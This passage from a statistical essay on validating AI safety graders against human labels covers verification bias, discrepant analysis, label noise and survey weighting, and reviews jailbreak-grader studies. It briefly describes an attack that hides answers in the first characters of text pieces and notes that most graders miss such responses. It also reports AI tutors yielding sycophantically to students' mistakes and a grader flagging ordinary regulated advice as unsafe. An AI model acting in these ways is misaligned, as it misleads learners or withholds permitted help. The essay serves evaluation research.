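Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that needs labels on some of the passed cases. As de Groot and colleagues describe it, researchers calculate, for each test result, the share of checked patients who have the disease. They apply that share to the unchecked patients with the same result, then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

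Suppose people also label 300 randomly chosen outputs that the grader passed, and 6 of them (2%) are harmful. The correction assumes that 2% of all 9,500 passed outputs, or 190, are harmful.

| | Labelled outputs only | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 400 of 406 (99%) | 400 of 590 (68%) |
| Specificity | 294 of 394 (75%) | 9,310 of 9,410 (99%) |

In general, let q be the share of outputs that the grader flags, v the share of labelled flagged outputs that are harmful, and w the share of labelled passed outputs that are harmful. Then

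sensitivity = qv / (qv + (1 − q)w).

The first section's confusion table, from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, gives a sensitivity of 88%. By this formula, that figure applies when the grader flags half of all responses. If it flagged 10% of them, with the same v (99%) and w (13%), its sensitivity would be 46%.

The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, the choice of which ones to label is unrelated to whether they are harmful. Random sampling ensures this. But if reviewers had picked 300 passed outputs that looked suspicious and found 30 harmful ones, the corrected estimates would be 950 missed harms and a sensitivity of 30%, even if the grader had missed only 190.

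Recording why each output was chosen for labeling can help. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests* (2022) describes a version of the correction for studies in which the results of three tests determine who gets checked. De Groot and colleagues also recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis several times using everything known about the patient. Both methods assume that the recorded information explains who was checked, and researchers cannot test that assumption from the data.

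A few labels can also decide the result. Each harmful output found among the 300 represents about 32 in the population. If 6 are found, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed harms runs from about 70 to 410, so sensitivity could be from 49% to 85%. If none are found, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%, but the sample would still be consistent with a true value of 81%. A 2008 simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, reached the conclusion in its title.

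If people label no passed outputs, w is unknown and the correction can't be used. The same study gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, so they have little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

### What flagged outputs can still show

Partial verification doesn't bias precision if people choose which outputs to label based only on the grader's verdict. De Groot and colleagues make the same point about the predictive values of medical tests. If people label only the most alarming flagged outputs, precision will be biased too.

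Labels on flagged outputs can also be used to compare two graders, as long as people check everything that either one flags. Suppose grader A is the one in the example, and grader B flags 700 of the same 10,000 outputs, 440 of them harmful and 260 harmless. If D is the total number of harmful outputs, A's sensitivity is 400/D and B's is 440/D. D is unknown, but it cancels out of the ratio, so B is 1.1 times as sensitive as A. By the same reasoning, B's false positive rate is 2.6 times A's.

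A rough estimate of D can be enough to choose between the two graders. B's sensitivity is higher by 40/D, and its false positive rate is higher by 160/(10,000 − D). These differences are equal when D is 2,000, so B has the higher balanced accuracy if less than 20% of the outputs are harmful. A has the higher F1 if less than 15% are. A team that is sure less than 15% of outputs are harmful therefore knows which grader scores higher on each measure, without labelling any outputs that both graders passed.

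The comparison fails if people label only the outputs that A flagged. The harmful outputs that B caught and A missed would have no labels, so B could never appear more sensitive than A.

### A study of outputs that one grader had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders only on outputs that a fifth grader had flagged. It concludes that, on responses to adversarial attacks, graders perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip".

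The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and gave them to four models, directly and with several kinds of attack. A grader called StrongREJECT scored the responses from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.5. People rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers did 2,370 of the ratings themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers on whether the response was harmful 95% of the time.

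They left out the responses that StrongREJECT had passed because most attempts produced a refusal or an irrelevant response. Labelling these responses would have used up the budget on cases with few informative disagreements.

They then tested the other graders on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack. The HarmBench benchmark's own classifier correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to direct requests and 58% of another's. Another grader, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's responses, depending on the attack. The paper gives the average accuracy of all four graders as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

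These results are far worse than earlier ones. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974 on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench's own validation set. The researchers attribute such gaps to differences between ordinary validation data and attacked models' responses, but the way they selected responses could also produce accuracy near 50%.

StrongREJECT itself is the simplest example. It flagged every response in the balanced subset, so its accuracy there is exactly 50%, however accurate it is on all responses. Any grader that always agreed with it would also score 50%. A grader that usually agrees with it can score not much higher, even if it is good overall. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and StrongREJECT flags 400 of those and 400 harmless ones. Another grader might have these results:

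| | All 10,000 responses | The 800 that StrongREJECT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 450 of 500 (90%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Harmless responses passed | 9,100 of 9,500 (96%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Every harmless response in the filtered set is one that already fooled StrongREJECT, and many of those will fool other graders too.

The filter also affects AUROC. The researchers used ROC curves to check whether a different threshold would help, and the curves suggest it wouldn't help much for these responses. But the filter had removed most refusals, which are probably the easiest harmless responses to rank. Suppose JailJudge scores a harmful response above one of StrongREJECT's false alarms 60% of the time, and above any other harmless response 99% of the time. If those false alarms make up 5% of all harmless responses, JailJudge's AUROC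 would be 0.97 when the same harmful responses are compared with all harmless ones.

The filter may not fully explain these accuracies. If the HarmBench classifier still caught 97% of harmful responses, an accuracy of 58% would mean that it passed only about 19% of the harmless ones, which is plausible for a set of another grader's false alarms. But at that sensitivity, it would score 49% even if it flagged every harmless response. In the group where it scored 45%, it must therefore have missed at least 10% of the harmful responses. This could be chance, since each combination of model and attack has only about 137 responses on average, with a margin of error of about eight points. It could also reflect a difference in definitions, because the human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

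### Why flagged outputs might be the right population

The researchers have good reason to care about flagged responses, because a standard evaluation counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any response the attack produces. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 harmless responses, and the evaluation would record a success. High specificity on a large number of refusals therefore gives little assurance that reported successes are real.

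This argument works best for StrongREJECT, because people labelled responses it had flagged, so their labels estimate its precision directly. It also works for a second grader that checks StrongREJECT's flags, although the natural distribution would then be all flagged responses rather than the balanced subset. It is weaker for a grader used alone, because a team using only JailJudge, for example, would count all of JailJudge's flags, including false alarms on responses that StrongREJECT did not flag and nobody labelled.

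The paper leaves StrongREJECT's precision unclear because its counts and percentages don't match. It reports that 1,437 (78%) of the 6,642 responses StrongREJECT flagged were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also states that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises from 1 to 5, which suggests that the counts are right and the percentages are swapped. Precision was 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are. The lower figure would be strong evidence for the researchers' view that many reported attack successes are false.

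The study therefore gives good reason to distrust success rates based on unchecked flags, but it doesn't establish that graders are near chance on attacked models' responses in general. The same limit applies to JudgeStressTest, a set of especially hard cases that the researchers drew from these labels. Labeling a few hundred randomly chosen responses that StrongREJECT had passed would help show how much of the low accuracy comes from the filter.

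### Re-checking only the disagreements

A team that has a label for every output but suspects some are wrong can save effort by re-checking only the outputs where the grader and the label disagree, then correcting those labels and recalculating the scores. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It assumes that the grader and the label are both right whenever they agree.

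Discrepant analysis can't lower the agreement between a grader and the labels. If the two disagree on d of N outputs, their agreement starts at (N − d)/N. Reviewers re-check only those d outputs and change k of the labels. Because a label can only be harmful or harmless, every changed label now matches the grader. The other outputs aren't re-checked, so the grader and labels still agree on them. Agreement is now (N − d + k)/N, which is at least as high as before because k can't be negative.

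Sensitivity, specificity and F1 can't fall either, because each change turns a false positive into a true positive or a false negative into a true negative. If the grader produces scores, AUROC can fall when an output newly relabelled as harmful scores below some of the remaining false positives.

Re-checking only the disagreements can improve agreement even when the reviewers are wrong. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that even a coin flip would do so. It also gives an example in which the re-check is perfect but the result is still misleading. A new test and an older one disagree about 9 of 220 patients, and a perfect reference test shows that the new test is right about 8 of them.

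| New test | Compared with the older test | After re-checking disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40 of 44 (91%) | 45 of 46 (98%) | 44 of 51 (86%) |
| Specificity | 171 of 176 (97%) | 174 of 174 (100%) | 168 of 169 (99%) |
| Overall agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

The estimate of sensitivity was already too high, and re-checking only the disagreements raised it further. Both tests had missed the same six patients, and nobody re-checked them because the tests agreed. The FDA advises against reporting sensitivity or specificity from a table revised this way, and says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

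### Discrepant analysis in chlamydia testing

In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) had already criticised the method's use in studies of DNA-based tests for chlamydia, arguing that it biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards even when a perfect test settles the disagreements.

Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests*, reviewed nine studies and found that six used discrepant analysis, even though all six were published after Hadgu's criticism of it.

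In a more recent example, *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test*, Harding-Esch, Cousins and colleagues (2018) compared a rapid test with the clinics' routine test in 709 women. The two tests disagreed about 25 women, and the researchers ran a third test on those 25 samples only, citing limited budget and time.

| Rapid test | Compared with the routine test | After the third test |
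|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 45 of 51 (88%) | 49 of 51 (96%) |
| Specificity | 639 of 658 (97.1%) | 643 of 658 (97.7%) |

The third test matched the routine test in 17 of the 25 disagreements. The rapid test's sensitivity still rose by eight points, because those 17 cases had already counted as errors and the other 8 now counted as correct. The figures in the first column can be calculated from the published counts, but the paper's abstract gives only those in the second.

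The bias can be small. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates computed by discrepant analysis*, concluded that the bias in specificity is small and usually less than the bias from simply comparing a DNA-based test with a laboratory culture. They found that the accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depends critically on whether culture ever gives false positives.

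### Relabelling conflicts in a hallucination benchmark

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* to test how well language models detect hallucinations, meaning claims in a summary that the source article does not support. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two existing datasets with human labels. When the two models and the label did not all agree, two reviewers read the summary and chose a new label. They left the label unchanged when all three agreed.

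Measured accuracy rose for both models on both datasets, by between 2.3 and 8.5 percentage points. For the smaller dataset, QAGS-C, the published percentages are detailed enough to work out where the gains came from. It has 235 summaries, of which 41 had a conflict:

| Who disagreed with the original label | Summaries | Labels changed | Change in GPT's correct answers | Change in Gemini's correct answers |
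|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 21 | 15 | +15 | +15 |
| GPT only | 12 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Gemini only | 8 | 6 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | +10 | +20 |

When labels are changed only where at least one of two models disagrees with them, the models' average accuracy cannot fall, although one model's accuracy can. If only one model disagrees with a label, changing it raises that model's accuracy and lowers the other's by the same amount. If both disagree, changing it raises both. On QAGS-C, average accuracy rose by 15 summaries, or 6.4 points. Settling every conflict by coin flip would have raised it by about 4.5 points.

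The results for the larger dataset, SummEval, are less reliable. The reviewers checked only the first 100 of 242 conflicts, and the researchers extrapolated to the rest. The researchers estimate that both models matched the new label on 92.4% of summaries, but they also report that GPT matched it on 91.0% and Gemini on 90.7%. These figures can't all be right, because the share both models matched can't be higher than the share either one matched. If the other 142 conflicts resembled the 100 that people checked, the gains would have been about 6 points for GPT and 11 for Gemini, rather than the reported 2.3 and 3.8.

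The review was not independent of the models either. The two reviewers had co-written the study, and they could see the original label, each model's reasons and the words each model had marked as unsupported. If they couldn't agree after discussion, a vote decided the label, and the two models being tested each had a vote. According to the FDA guidance, using a test's own result to decide the reference answer tends to favour the test. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' reasons can influence reviewers.

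Their defence is that many of the original labels were wrong. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. The second result would be very unlikely if the reviewers had chosen at random. The reviewers may have accepted some mistaken claims because of the models' reasons, but those reasons also included particular words that the reviewers could check against the article. Atasoy and colleagues reasonably conclude that one round of human labelling should not be treated as definitive for a task like this.

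The unchecked agreements may contain errors too, so finding errors in the labels does not show how much the benchmark had underestimated the models. On QAGS-C, 15 wrong labels among the 194 three-way agreements, or 7.7%, would cancel the average gain. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, reviewers overturned 10% of the agreements they checked. Those agreements were between two graders, with no earlier human label to support them, so the error rate on QAGS-C is probably lower.

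## Can labels on contested cases serve as the standard?

A validation score counts every mismatch between the grader and the human label as the grader's mistake. On contested cases, the human label is often wrong, and sometimes the policy gives no right answer.

### Mistakes and unsettled questions

Two people can label the same output differently because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading the instructions, or because the policy doesn't settle the case. More careful reading can fix only the first kind of disagreement. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), in which government institutes tested AI agents in nine languages, gives examples of unsettled questions, such as whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

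Asking the same person twice helps separate the two causes. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged an item repeatedly with no memory of their earlier answers. If a rater departs from that label with probability f, two of their answers will differ with probability 2f(1 − f). For a well-known dataset of toxic comments, the estimate of f averaged about 12%, so raters would contradict themselves about 21% of the time.

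Gordon and colleagues use f to remove mistakes from the votes. If a share v of raters call a comment toxic, the share whose primary label is toxic is (v − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if v is below f. With f at 12%, a 40% vote becomes 37%, a 20% vote becomes 11% and a 10% vote becomes zero. A lone dissent is therefore probably a mistake, but most of the disagreement in a nearly even split is real.

Much of the disagreement about safety is real. In the DICES dataset, 112 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations on sensitive topics. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) randomly divided the raters into two halves and found that the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95. So a conversation that splits one half of the raters will usually split the other half too.

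They also read the conversations on which GPT-4 and most raters disagreed. GPT-4 passed 27 that most raters called unsafe, 17 of which were innocuous replies to requests for medical, legal, financial or personal advice. It flagged 21 that most raters passed, usually because the chatbot had made a biased statement or replied neutrally to a hateful one. GPT-4 and the raters applied different policies. Graders can also differ from one another in this way. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most advice in regulated fields as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

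Selecting for disagreement picks up both labeling mistakes and cases with no settled answer. In the earlier invented population of 10,000 outputs, 500 were contested. If the labels were wrong on 20% of the contested outputs and 1% of the clear ones, about 2% of all labels in the population would be wrong. In the enriched set of 400 contested and 100 clear outputs, about 16% of the labels would be wrong.

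Contested cases can also make up most of the harmful class. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of raters saw hate speech in 5% of the tweets, but all raters saw it in only 1.3%. About three-quarters of the positive labels were therefore contested. With enough raters, few cases of any kind get unanimous labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement.

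### How label errors change AUROC

Let a be the share of cases labelled harmful that are really harmless, and b the share of cases labelled harmless that are really harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a formula for errors that are unrelated to the grader's score within each true class:

observed AUROC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½).

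For example, suppose the true AUROC is 0.95, and a and b are both 0.2. Pairs of one case labelled harmful and one labelled harmless then fall into three groups:

| Labels in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the case labelled harmful scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 0.95 |
| One wrong | 32% | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 4% | 0.05 |

When only one label in a pair is wrong, the two cases are actually both harmful or both harmless, so the grader is equally likely to score either one higher. The weighted average is 0.77. Even a perfect grader would have an AUROC of only 0.80 against these labels.

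Unlike the true AUROC, a and b depend on prevalence. The next table shows the result for the same grader if raters mislabel 5% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones.

| Prevalence | a | b | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.905 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% | 0.803 |
| 1% | 84% | 0.05% | 0.572 |

When harm is rare, many positive labels are wrong, as with imperfect reference diagnoses in medicine. Enriching the set with harmful cases lowers the share of positive labels that are wrong if raters' error rates stay the same. Enrichment helps less if the added cases are contested, because raters make more mistakes on those than on obviously harmless outputs.

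The formula applies the same linear change to every grader's AUROC, so label errors of this kind don't alter which grader scores higher. Menon and colleagues prove the same for balanced accuracy. But the errors do shrink the gap between graders. When a and b are both 0.2, a true difference of 0.05 becomes 0.03, and detecting it takes almost three times as many labels, even if each measurement is no noisier.

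A team that knows a and b can reverse the formula. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) does this for labels randomly flipped to protect privacy, where the flip rate is known. Nobody knows the exact error rate of human raters, and small changes in the assumed rate can greatly change the corrected AUROC. If the observed AUROC is 0.77 and a and b are both assumed to be 15%, the true AUROC would be 0.89. Assuming 20% gives 0.95, and assuming 25% gives 1.04, which is impossible.

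In a set that mixes clear and contested cases, label errors are usually related to the score. They fall mainly on cases with middling scores, where a wrong label makes fewer comparisons come out wrong than it would at either extreme. The formula then overstates the damage, and reversing it makes the grader look too good. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for a broad class of errors that vary from case to case, a method that learns the best ranking from enough noisy labels also learns the best ranking for the true ones. That result is about learning with unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that two imperfect graders will rank in the same order on noisy labels as on true ones.

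### Mistakes that graders and raters share

Label errors can also raise a grader's score if the grader makes the same errors. Suppose a grader and a set of labels are each correct on 80 of 100 contested outputs. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 68. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they will agree on all 100, and the grader will appear to have made no mistakes.

The risk is greatest when models help write the labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese safety benchmark with 37,660 responses. Three models labelled every response, and a fourth reviewed the ones they disagreed on. Experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can miss errors the labelling models share.

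They tested seven other graders against the finished labels, and the results show that different graders can miss many of the same unsafe responses. One type of attack hides the answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text. The labels mark 976 responses to this attack as unsafe, and no grader caught more than 26% of them. If a majority vote of those seven graders had supplied the labels, most of these responses would have been labeled safe, and graders that missed them would have been scored as correct.

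### When raters remain divided

If the policy doesn't settle a case, a majority label hides the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues therefore score a classifier against each rater's primary label. In 2021, toxicity classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.95 against majority labels. Even a classifier that always gave the majority's verdict would have scored 0.73 against individual raters. That figure measures disagreement among the raters, so better models would not change it.

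However, a grader could reach an AUROC above 0.73, because the oracle answers only yes or no. Suppose no rater objects to 80% of comments, 40% of raters object to another 10%, and 90% object to the last 10%. The oracle flags only the last group, which gives it an AUROC of 0.84 against individual raters. A grader that scored each comment by the share of raters who object would reach 0.98. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) shows how to estimate the best achievable AUROC from such shares. When each share comes from a limited number of votes, the bound on the estimate's error has an extra term that halves when the number of votes quadruples.

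How a grader compares with people depends on how many people's ratings are averaged. On DICES, GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the average of all 112 raters, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. One person's label can therefore be a worse guide to the group's view than the grader being tested, but a small panel's average can be a better one.

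Comparisons on contested cases alone can be more misleading. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied graders of software documentation and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the code summaries that divided human raters most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The humans' agreement with one another was close to zero, so GPT-4-turbo seemed much better than people.

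Selecting cases on which these raters disagreed had lowered their measured agreement with each other, while GPT-4-turbo's ratings were not used in the selection. He and colleagues tested this by putting a human in the grader's place. They held out one of the three raters, used the other two to pick the contested summaries, and compared the held-out rater's agreement with the pair's median to the pair's agreement with each other.

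| In the grader's place | Lead over the other raters, Java | Lead over the other raters, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, same summaries | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The human had a larger "superhuman" lead than GPT-4-turbo.

Pooling ratings creates a second advantage, because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. Six raters judged how well commit messages (developers' notes on code changes) explained the reason for a change. On contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the raters' median was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Across all cases, contested or not, humans led in all nine comparisons.

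These tests involved code rather than harm, but the same problem would affect a safety grader. A team that wants to claim its grader matches people on contested cases should have one group of raters select the cases and another group label them. It should then score a held-out human the same way it scores the grader.

### Leaving disputed cases out

Some teams avoid these problems by excluding contested cases, which usually biases scores upward. In the invented population of 10,000, removing the 500 contested outputs would raise the grader's AUROC from 0.958 to 0.999, but it would also remove 200 of the 295 harmful outputs. F1 could rise or fall, because the share of harmful outputs would drop from 3% to 1%.

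Yang and colleagues labelled 465 of their responses "disputed" and left them out of sensitivity, F1 and similar measures. These are 1.2% of the total, so leaving them out has a limited effect on overall scores. The most sensitive grader caught 63.5% of unsafe responses to the attack prompts. If every disputed response were unsafe, that grader's true sensitivity would be between 60% and 66%.

The effect is larger for some attacks. Two encoded-text attacks account for 365 of the 465 disputed responses. In one of them, 319 responses are labeled unsafe and 150 disputed, so up to a third of the unsafe responses could be missing from the test.

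Yang and colleagues handle a grader's own uncertainty more openly. One grader, Qwen3Guard, can answer "disputed", and they report its results with those answers counted as safe and as unsafe. Counting them as unsafe raises its sensitivity from 45% to 60% and its false positive rate from 7% to 15%. Teams could also score a grader twice when reference labels are disputed, once with all the disputed cases counted as harmful and once with all of them counted as harmless.

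In the joint exercise on AI agents, annotators could mark a task "NA" if no verdict applied, for example because of a technical failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left these tasks out when it compared graders with humans, noting that they were often difficult even for people to assess. On the remaining tasks, one grader disagreed with humans 15% to 36% of the time and the other 23% to 41%, depending on the language.

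Some annotators chose NA more readily than others, which could account for part of the variation between languages. If one annotator marks 30 of 156 tasks NA and the grader disagrees on 25 of the other 126, the disagreement rate is 20%. If another annotator judges all 156 and the grader disagrees on the same 25 plus half of those 30, the rate is 26%.

Gordon and colleagues object to dropping disputed cases because such cases still occur in use, and because dropping them hides views that users hold. Dropping a case is defensible when the policy truly gives no answer, since the grader can't be wrong about it. But dropping all disputed cases removes bad labels and hard cases together, so we can't tell from a higher score how much of the gain came from each.

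### How the mix of cases changes the raters

Even a careful rater's threshold can depend on how common harmful cases are in the set. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts show a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The setting also changed, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

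Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. People judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

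Feedback seems to explain the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people became less willing to report a rare target when they learned after each answer whether it was right, and more willing when they got no feedback.

Safety raters often get little feedback. If they respond like the experiment participants who got none, they will apply a narrower definition of harm to a set full of harmful outputs than to ordinary traffic, and will label some borderline outputs differently in each. Regular correction could instead lead them to apply a broader definition to the harmful set. A team can measure the shift by placing the same borderline outputs in a mostly harmless batch and a mostly harmful one, randomly assigning each rater to one batch, and comparing the labels.

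## How can weighting recover the metrics for ordinary traffic?

A team that picked outputs at random within each stratum can use weighting to undo the effect of enrichment on its metrics. It needs to know how many outputs each stratum contains and how many of them people labelled. The method comes from survey research, where interviewers often question extra members of small groups and analysts then give each of those people less weight.

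### Counting each label by what it stands for

An output's inclusion probability is the chance that the team picks it for labelling, and its sampling weight is one divided by that probability. If people label 100 randomly chosen outputs from a stratum of 9,500, each has an inclusion probability of 1 in 95 and a weight of 95, so each labelled output represents 95 outputs in the stratum.

In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator for the total of any quantity in a population:

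estimated total = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of labelled case i, and zᵢ is the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a missed harm and 0 for anything else. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeated samples, but any single estimate can be far off.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator turns the total into an average by dividing it by the known size of the population, while the Hájek estimator divides it by the sum of the weights. If a team draws a fixed number of outputs from each stratum, the weights add up to the size of the population and the two estimators are identical. They differ when the team makes a separate random draw for each output to decide whether to include it, because the sum of the weights then varies.

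*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) shows how much the Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimates can differ. In its example, ten cases all have a value of 1, so the true average is 1. Nine of them each have a 50% chance of being in the sample, and the tenth has a chance of 1 in 100,000. If the sample contains four of the nine, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 0.8. If it also contains the tenth, the estimate rises to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both samples.

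The Hájek estimator has a small bias, but *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a guide to weights in survey experiments, notes that its overall error is often smaller. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) adds that this improvement isn't guaranteed. Teams that validate graders rarely have to choose, because F1, sensitivity and AUROC are ratios of weighted totals, so the population size cancels out and only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

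### Weighted F1

To calculate a weighted F1, replace each count in the confusion table with the sum of the weights of the cases in that cell. The example of 10,000 outputs from earlier has 9,500 clear outputs and 500 contested ones, and people labelled 100 of the first and 400 of the second. Clear outputs therefore have a weight of 95 and contested ones a weight of 1.25. Suppose that, at some threshold, the grader gives these results:

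| | Contested (weight 1.25) | Clear (weight 95) | Plain count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 96 | 1 | 97 | 215 |
| Missed harms | 64 | 0 | 64 | 80 |
| False alarms | 108 | 1 | 109 | 230 |
| True negatives | 132 | 98 | 230 | 9,475 |

The weighted counts add up to 10,000. Weighting raises sensitivity from 60% to 73%, specificity from 68% to 98%, and F1 from 0.53 to 0.58. F1 changes little because weighting multiplies correct flags and errors by similar factors, about 2.2 for correct flags and about 1.8 for missed harms and false alarms combined.

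Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested weighted sensitivity and specificity on data where they knew the true values. They treated 116,761 respondents to a US survey on drug use as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000, sampling age groups at different rates. Each sampled person over 65 represented about four people in the population, and each one aged 18 to 25 represented about 17. They then trained classifiers to predict drug use and compared the measured accuracy with the accuracy in the full population. Unweighted figures could misrepresent accuracy in the full population, and weighting corrected for the sampling.

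Some recent evaluations of graders use the same weights. For *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark of edits to computer-aided designs, two experts inspected 800 records, up to 20 from each combination of system, type of edit and automated verdict. The weighted results showed that the grader's errors were mainly missed failures. Its precision was 1.000 for three systems, but its sensitivity was lower for more difficult systems.

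In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, seven from each combination of experimental condition and grader score. The raters' average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. Without weights, the estimated difference between the grader and the raters was off by more than 0.38 in one condition, nearly as large as the gap between the strictest and most lenient raters. With weights, the grader scored 0.067 below the average rater.

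Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) used 250 human labels in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, over-sampling responses near the threshold. When they projected the disagreements back by stratum, attack success rates changed by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points, and no main ranking reversed.

### Weighted AUROC

AUROC compares pairs, so each pair needs a weight. A harmful output that stands for 1.25 outputs and a harmless one that stands for 95 together represent 1.25 × 95 = 118.75 pairs in the population. Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, give the general formula:

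weighted AUROC = Σₕ Σₙ wₕwₙ I(h, n) / Σₕ Σₙ wₕwₙ

The sums run over every harmful output h and harmless output n, and I(h, n) is 1 if h scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, the unweighted AUROC of the enriched set was 0.704.

| Harmful output | Harmless output | Pairs in the enriched set | Weight of each pair | Pairs represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 99 | 9,025 | 893,475 |
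| Clear | Contested | 240 | 118.75 | 28,500 |
| Contested | Clear | 15,840 | 118.75 | 1,881,000 |
| Contested | Contested | 38,400 | 1.5625 | 60,000 |

The last column has the same proportions as the population, so the weighted AUROC is 0.958, the population's own figure.

Multiplying the two weights is a slight approximation. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant $R^2$ via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) notes that an exact calculation needs the probability that both members of a pair are in the sample. For two outputs from different strata, that probability is the product of their individual probabilities of being sampled. For two clear outputs in the example, it is about 1% lower than the product, because picking one leaves fewer places for the other. A 1% error has almost no effect on the result, but the error could matter for a stratum with only a handful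 of labels.

Free software can do these calculations. Iparragirre and colleagues added their methods to the R package svyROC, and *svylearn* (2026) presents a package that computes weighted AUROC and weighted confusion tables.

### A sycophancy rate of 14% or 23%

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* reports that AI tutors gave in to students' mistakes in 14.1% of 4,529 test responses. The weighted rate, calculated from its published figures, is about 23%.

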